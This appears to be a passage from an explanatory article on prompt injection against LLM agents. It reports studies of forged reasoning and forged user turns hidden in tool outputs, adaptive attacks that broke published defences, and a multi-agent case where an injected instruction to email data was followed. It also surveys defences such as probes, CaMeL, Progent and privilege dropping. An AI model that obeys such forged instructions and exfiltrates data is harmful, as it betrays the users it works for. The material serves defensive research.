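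The researchers exploited this confusion by writing text that imitated a model's private reasoning and justified a forbidden request. They put it in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Ordinary injections made most of the models upload a secret file in 0% to 2% of attempts, and the imitation raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a related chat test, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rephrased the same arguments in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

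Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections without false reasoning. They made 1,000 attempts using one command in 212 different frames, some of which just included a statement that the text came from the user. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe gave the command the lowest scores as user text to 70% where it gave the highest. Such a statement might affect a model for reasons unrelated to roles, but the scores still predicted success among frames that declared the same role.

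Such a probe is less effective at detecting injections. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adapted it for this purpose and measured the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one. That chance ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Forged users in ordinary text

Edelman and colleagues doubt that models rely on style alone. Their October 2026 paper tests attacks that imitate both the content of a user's message and the structure around it. *Role spoofing* means getting a model to mistake untrusted text for a message from the user or developer. In these tests, the attacker impersonated the user.

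The attacker controlled the text of one tool output. Any markers in that text reached the model as ordinary tokens, so the defence Zhan and colleagues studied was already in place. The text imitated an exchange in which the assistant had finished its first task and the user had asked for another. AgentDojo normally escapes newlines, quotation marks and other characters in such text, but the researchers left them unescaped in the main tests because they wanted to test the models rather than the format of a particular tool.

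A model may refuse a harmful task, or fail at it, no matter who asks. The researchers therefore also had the real user request each of the attacker's tasks, and divided the success rate of the forged requests by that of the genuine ones. They tested each model on more than 100 random pairs of AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Model | Ratio | Forged user asks | Real user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
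| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models carried out the forged user's requests about as often as the real user's. Opus 5's excess over 100% is within the margin of error, so it probably doesn't obey forged requests more readily than real ones.

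The researchers built a second test from 24 everyday tasks, such as forwarding an email or changing a thermostat. They drew both the user's task and the attacker's from this list, so the attacker's request was no more unusual than the user's. The forgery succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, in about 99% of cases on Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Escaping the attacker's characters did little to stop the attack, and the model could still read the false conversation. With AgentDojo's usual YAML format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, while the attack failed on Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON and escaped newlines and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

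These results look worse for escaping than those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that turning forged markers into ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of four model families. However, Zhan and colleagues compared ordinary tokens with reserved ones, while Edelman and colleagues compared a forged user with a real one and did not test reserved markers. Escaping may well have weakened Edelman and colleagues' attack and still left the forged user nearly as persuasive as the real one.

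The forgeries differed too. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed wrapper for each model family around instructions from a published collection, while the newer attack added a plausible conversation to the false structure. Edelman and colleagues attribute their higher rates to a better implementation of the attack, but the models also differ in age and size, and neither paper separates these causes. Escaping had little effect on Qwen3-8B in the earlier experiments, and in this respect Qwen3-8B may be closer to current models than Llama-3.1 was.

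### Who said what?

To separate style from structure, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They used two kinds of misleading conversation:

- For *misleading content*, they put several real messages, including some that sounded like a user or an assistant, inside a single message without any false markers.
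- For *false structure*, they filled every message with random web text, so that style gave no clue, and surrounded part of a message with imitation markers. They tried several imitations on each model and kept the most effective.

Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with false structure. The results also depended on the wording of the question, so they don't show that any model always relies on the same mixture of clues. Still, they explain why a forgery that combines misleading content with false structure is so effective, and they show that style isn't the only factor.

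To compute the right answer, a program only has to find the last reserved token that opens a message and read the role after it. The paper's appendix proves that a very small neural network could do this with two layers of *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets.

In the proof, the network looks for the role name that currently applies, and scores each position partly by the expression β(*n* + *s* + η*f*). The value *n* is 1 at a role name, *s* measures whether a genuine opening marker comes just before it, and *f* does the same for an imitation. β sets how strongly the network favours such positions. The number η determines how much imitations count:

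- If η is 0, the network identifies the true speaker in every conversation up to a chosen length, whatever an attacker writes.
- If η is 1, it accepts the latest role name after either a genuine marker or an imitation, so an attacker can choose the speaker.

In a conversation without imitations, *f* is zero everywhere and the network gives the same output for every value of η. Training on such conversations therefore can't favour the safe rule over the unsafe one. A terminal's programmer writes the control grammar into the parser, but a model's developer can only supply examples, and many rules may fit them equally well.

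### Resisting one clue, relying on the other

The researchers then observed a small network during training. Its conversations consisted of random tokens, with different tokens more common in user, tool and assistant text. Training followed three stages modelled on those of a real chat model.

1. In the first stage, 90% of the text had no markers at all, and the rest had imitation markers made of ordinary tokens.
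2. In the second, every message had genuine reserved markers. The network became almost perfect on clean conversations and resisted false structure, but misleading content fooled it. It was attending to the tokens inside each message and mostly ignoring the markers.
3. In the third, the researchers added messages with misleading content and trained the network to identify the true speaker anyway. It learned this well, but now false structure fooled it. Attacks that combined the two kept working, with only a small drop.

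The network learned to rely less on content and more on structure, but it did not learn to distinguish genuine markers from imitations. This pattern held on average over 64 training runs.

Results from a network this small might not hold for real models, so the researchers repeated the last step on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned two versions, each against one type of attack, and tested both on attacks that neither was trained on. The table shows how often each version named the right speaker.

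| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against false structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version perfectly learned the type of example it was trained on but learned almost nothing about the other type. A developer could train on both types at once, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist every attack in their paper. But they would still expect problems from some third clue that the training examples don't rule out.

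### Comparing the model's belief with the record

The software that runs a model assembles the prompt, so it can record who sent each message. If it can also determine which sender the model attributes each message to, a mismatch reveals role spoofing.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect forgeries by asking the model. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this method flagged every tool output that contained a forgery and no clean ones. But when an attacker added a request to attribute everything to the tool, it caught no forgeries on Gemma and only 25% on Qwen.

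They then trained linear probes to classify whether the model treated each token as part of a tool output. Ye and colleagues had trained their earlier probes on single messages, but these were trained on whole conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, so there was no style to learn from. The software raises an alarm if the probe classifies any token in a tool output as coming from the user or the assistant.

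The probes caught more than 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, and raised no false alarms on the clean test conversations. The attacker's extra request didn't help against the probes. They even did better than probes trained on realistic attacks.

These results cover two models and forgeries prepared in advance. They do not show how well the probes would work against an attacker who searches for text that misleads the model about its source while the probe still reports the true source. A probe needs access to the model's internal values, which a provider has and most customers don't. It also cannot detect an injection that doesn't disguise its source. If the model recognises an instruction as part of a web page and follows it anyway, the source the probe reports matches the recorded one, so the probe flags nothing.

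### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Most of the low attack success rates in this field come from tests on fixed collections of attacks. People wrote those attacks before the defence existed, so its designers could adjust it until it stopped them. A real attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences under those conditions. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the model's reactions and used the better texts to propose new ones. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from calculations on the model's internal values, from a language model trained by reinforcement, or from a search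 that imitates evolution. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero, but the rate rose above 90% for most of them under adaptive attack. For Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, it was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The 12 included StruQ and a successor to SecAlign, and the researchers concluded that none was robust.

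They gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. Their figures therefore measure what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often a random malicious web page succeeds. That rate may matter more for an email assistant with little access, but an agent that can move money needs a defence that withstands more than a few days of computing.

The same caution applies to *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models. Ye and colleagues took figures for standard attacks on chat models from OpenAI's system cards. With those attacks and with plain harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied 0–4% of the time. Imitating private reasoning raised the rate to 17–52% on the GPT-5 models and above 80% on the other three. The low figures correctly showed that the models had learned to resist the standard attacks, which is useful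 because many attackers copy known methods, but they didn't predict the result of a new attack.

The format of the test can affect the result as much as the attack does. Opus 5 resisted the forged user when tool outputs arrived as YAML and obeyed it when they arrived as JSON, so a developer who uses one format learns little from a rate measured in the other. Extra safeguards can also change the result. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes linear probes that flag injected instructions, so a reader needs to know whether a published rate applies to the model alone or to the model with those probes.

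Even a measured success rate of zero has a margin of error. If none of 208 attempts succeeds, as in several of StruQ's tests, the true rate for attacks of exactly that kind could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that met 100 such attacks would have about a three in four chance of obeying at least one.

A low success rate for the forged user can also mean that the model seldom does what anyone asks. Sonnet 5 was better than Opus 5 at telling the real user from the forged one, even though the forged user succeeded more often on Sonnet 5 (43.2%) than on Opus 5 (29.7%). Sonnet 5 carried out the same kinds of task for the real user 65.5% of the time, while Opus 5 did so only 28.6% of the time.

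## Putting a fixed grammar around the model

Escaping can't stop a model from obeying ordinary sentences, but the software around the model is easier to control. To send an email or make a payment, an agent has to issue a *tool call*, which names a function and gives its arguments in a set format. Ordinary code parses each call and can refuse to run it, whatever led the model to make it.

A developer can therefore let code decide which actions are possible and let untrusted text supply only values, such as a date or a file name, as a parameterised query does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply this principle strictly, saying that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action. They describe six designs that restrict agents to different degrees. In the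 simplest, which suits a customer service chatbot, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order, and never reads what the action returns. A more flexible design lets the agent read the results, but only after it has chosen which tools to call.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, in which Willison (2023) proposed using separate models for planning and reading.

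Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the researchers' main example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document he wanted. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
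address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone. It knows what each tool does, but it never sees the notes.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the document's name and Bob's address. It has no tools, so it can only return text. The interpreter keeps track of which values depend on which others, so it knows that both answers came from the notes.
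4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy doesn't accept the address, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. Adding an instruction to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail. Adding a false address for Bob is more dangerous, because the program already has a step that sends an email. Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls the first threat a control-flow attack and the second a data-flow attack. Separating the two models prevents control-flow attacks, and CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent data-flow attacks.

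The interpreter meets the conditions for escaping: it treats only the program's own steps as commands, its variables can safely hold any text, and it both enforces the rules and runs the steps. An injected instruction may still mislead the model that reads the text, but nothing executes that model's answer.

The plan can contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". An attacker can choose among the paths the planning model wrote but can't add another.

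In its published evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES, a related design that also labels data and tracks it through the agent's work, completed only modestly fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

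### Attacks that adapt to the defence

CaMeL's results, like the first results for trained defences, came from a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, but none of those defences restricts an agent's actions.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tests an adaptive attack on Progent, an "out-of-band" defence, meaning one that works outside the model. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls, but a language model writes that list and can extend it after reading a tool's output. The attack targeted this weakness by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already approved. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs.

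| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but during them the agent completed fewer tasks (27.1% with Progent, 45.2% without it) and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

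The result is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks of each type. Disguising the injection may also have made it less persuasive to the agent, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind, and describe the results as preliminary.

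*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that included CaMeL. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. The table compares the results with CaMeL to those with no defence.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
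| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

Adapting the attack barely helped against CaMeL but helped a great deal against PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. One of these was a bill that contained the attacker's account number but no sentence that read as an instruction. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in such a bill, whereas CaMeL can check where the account number came from.

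This attacker did not know which defence it faced and had few attempts, so the test was much milder than the one that broke the trained defences. The result still suggests that restricting actions is sounder than recognising attacks.

CaMeL reduced task completion far more here than in its published evaluation, by 25 to 51 percentage points. The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, which weaker models do badly. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even strong models need a description of each tool's output format. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

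Nguyen and colleagues got a less favourable result when they adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to the command-line agents in INFUSE. Neither defence clearly reduced successful attacks on any of five models. They had replaced CaMeL's interpreter with a simpler check on commands, so the result doesn't show that the full system would fail. A single shell command can do almost anything, which probably makes it hard to write a rule that is both useful and safe.

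### The NCSC's design advice

The NCSC recommends building the whole system on the assumption that someone will eventually confuse the model. David C advises developers to imagine giving an attacker direct access to every tool the model can call, and to treat the worst the attacker could do as the possible impact of a prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, a language model may be the wrong choice.

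His main design rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so a model reading the email shouldn't have that right either.

He also recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls. An attacker usually needs several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

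A defence can use the terminology of this approach without restricting any actions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that labels each part of a prompt by source, then searches the less trusted parts for forbidden phrases and imitation role markers. In the paper's own test, the filter caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of the 50 harmless requests. But if a reworded attack gets through, the filter doesn't limit what the model can do.

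### A proof that dropping privileges works

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the proof checker Isabelle to verify a version of the rule about privileges. He compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections never let an attacker learn anything about the user's data that the attacker couldn't also learn from the imaginary agent.

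For example, Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the agent send the calendar, the attacker learns nothing they couldn't have learned by requesting a meeting. They do learn something extra if the injection makes the agent add a password reset code, because the plan never sends that code to anyone.

Dongol proves that any plan is secure in this sense if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. Even if the software withdraws the tool between the two reads, the injection can still expose anything private already in the agent's memory.

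The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text and that each injection causes a single tool call. It also assumes that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on which calls the software has refused. The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

An agent under this rule can summarise an email but can't reply to it. Software that blocks every action would also count as secure, so a developer has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its job.

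Asking the user for approval can restore some of the lost abilities, but an approval that isn't tied to specific text can be misused. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the software then permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can use her approval to send private data instead of her reply. Permitting only the exact text she approved prevents this, although someone who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data was identical to the reply.

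Willison worries that frequent requests for approval will tire users until they agree to everything, and that few people can write and maintain good security policies.

### What a fixed plan leaves exposed

An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data it handles. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's text.

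Developers can limit this kind of damage by narrowing the values they accept. In another of the paper's examples, an agent collects invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is included, which its author could also have achieved by writing a real invoice.

A summary can't be reduced to a yes or a no. If a document causes the reading model to summarize it falsely, no tool call goes wrong and the software has nothing to block. CaMeL's designers explicitly left this problem out of their goals, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, but a user may make an important decision based on the summary.

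The tags can also be wrong from the start, because these systems normally trust the user's message even if the user has pasted part of it from a web page. Private data can also leak through a program's behaviour as well as through the values it passes on. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks, one of which uses an error that the attacker can trigger.

### Tasks that the text has to direct

For some requests, the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do. A user may ask it to do everything on an online to-do list, or to buy something from a shop whose checkout page requires logging in first. A plan made in advance can't include steps that the agent discovers only by reading.

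Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it and all include helpful instructions from third parties. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except in the row for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
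|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Delimiters | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score here means little.

A less rigid design may work better. ROPE lets the agent choose its actions as it goes, but blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from untrusted text rather than the user. When Ma and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, GPT-4o mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it, while the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE stopped nearly all attacks but reduced task completion from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several of these researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

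ROPE still can't determine whether a stranger's instruction should be followed. If the user wants the agent to pay whatever account a bill specifies, the account number has to come from the bill, and someone must either approve it or trust its source.

### The model's output is untrusted too

Rehberger's attacks on terminals showed that a model's answer is untrusted text for the next program that receives it, and that program may be another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack. The applications database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated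 the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

The text was safe as a value in one program but became a command when a second model interpreted it, much as an encoded escape character becomes dangerous when a later program decodes it. To prevent this, the researchers split each request into a message that must not depend on any tool's output and a set of values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Across five models, attacks on a group of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two-part requests.

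Web browsers, databases and terminals have fixed grammars, so HTML escaping, parameterised queries and caret notation work on a model's answer as they do on any other untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a link in a model's answer can carry private data to an attacker's server. If the program escapes the answer, the browser displays the link's code as text and loads nothing. To offer working links, an application has to let some of that code through unescaped, and it then needs a rule for which addresses to accept.

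Escaping is suitable only when the model's answer is meant to be data. If the model's job is to write a database query, escaping the query would stop it from working. The developer then has to restrict what the model can do in the database, for example by giving the model an account with read-only access to one table.
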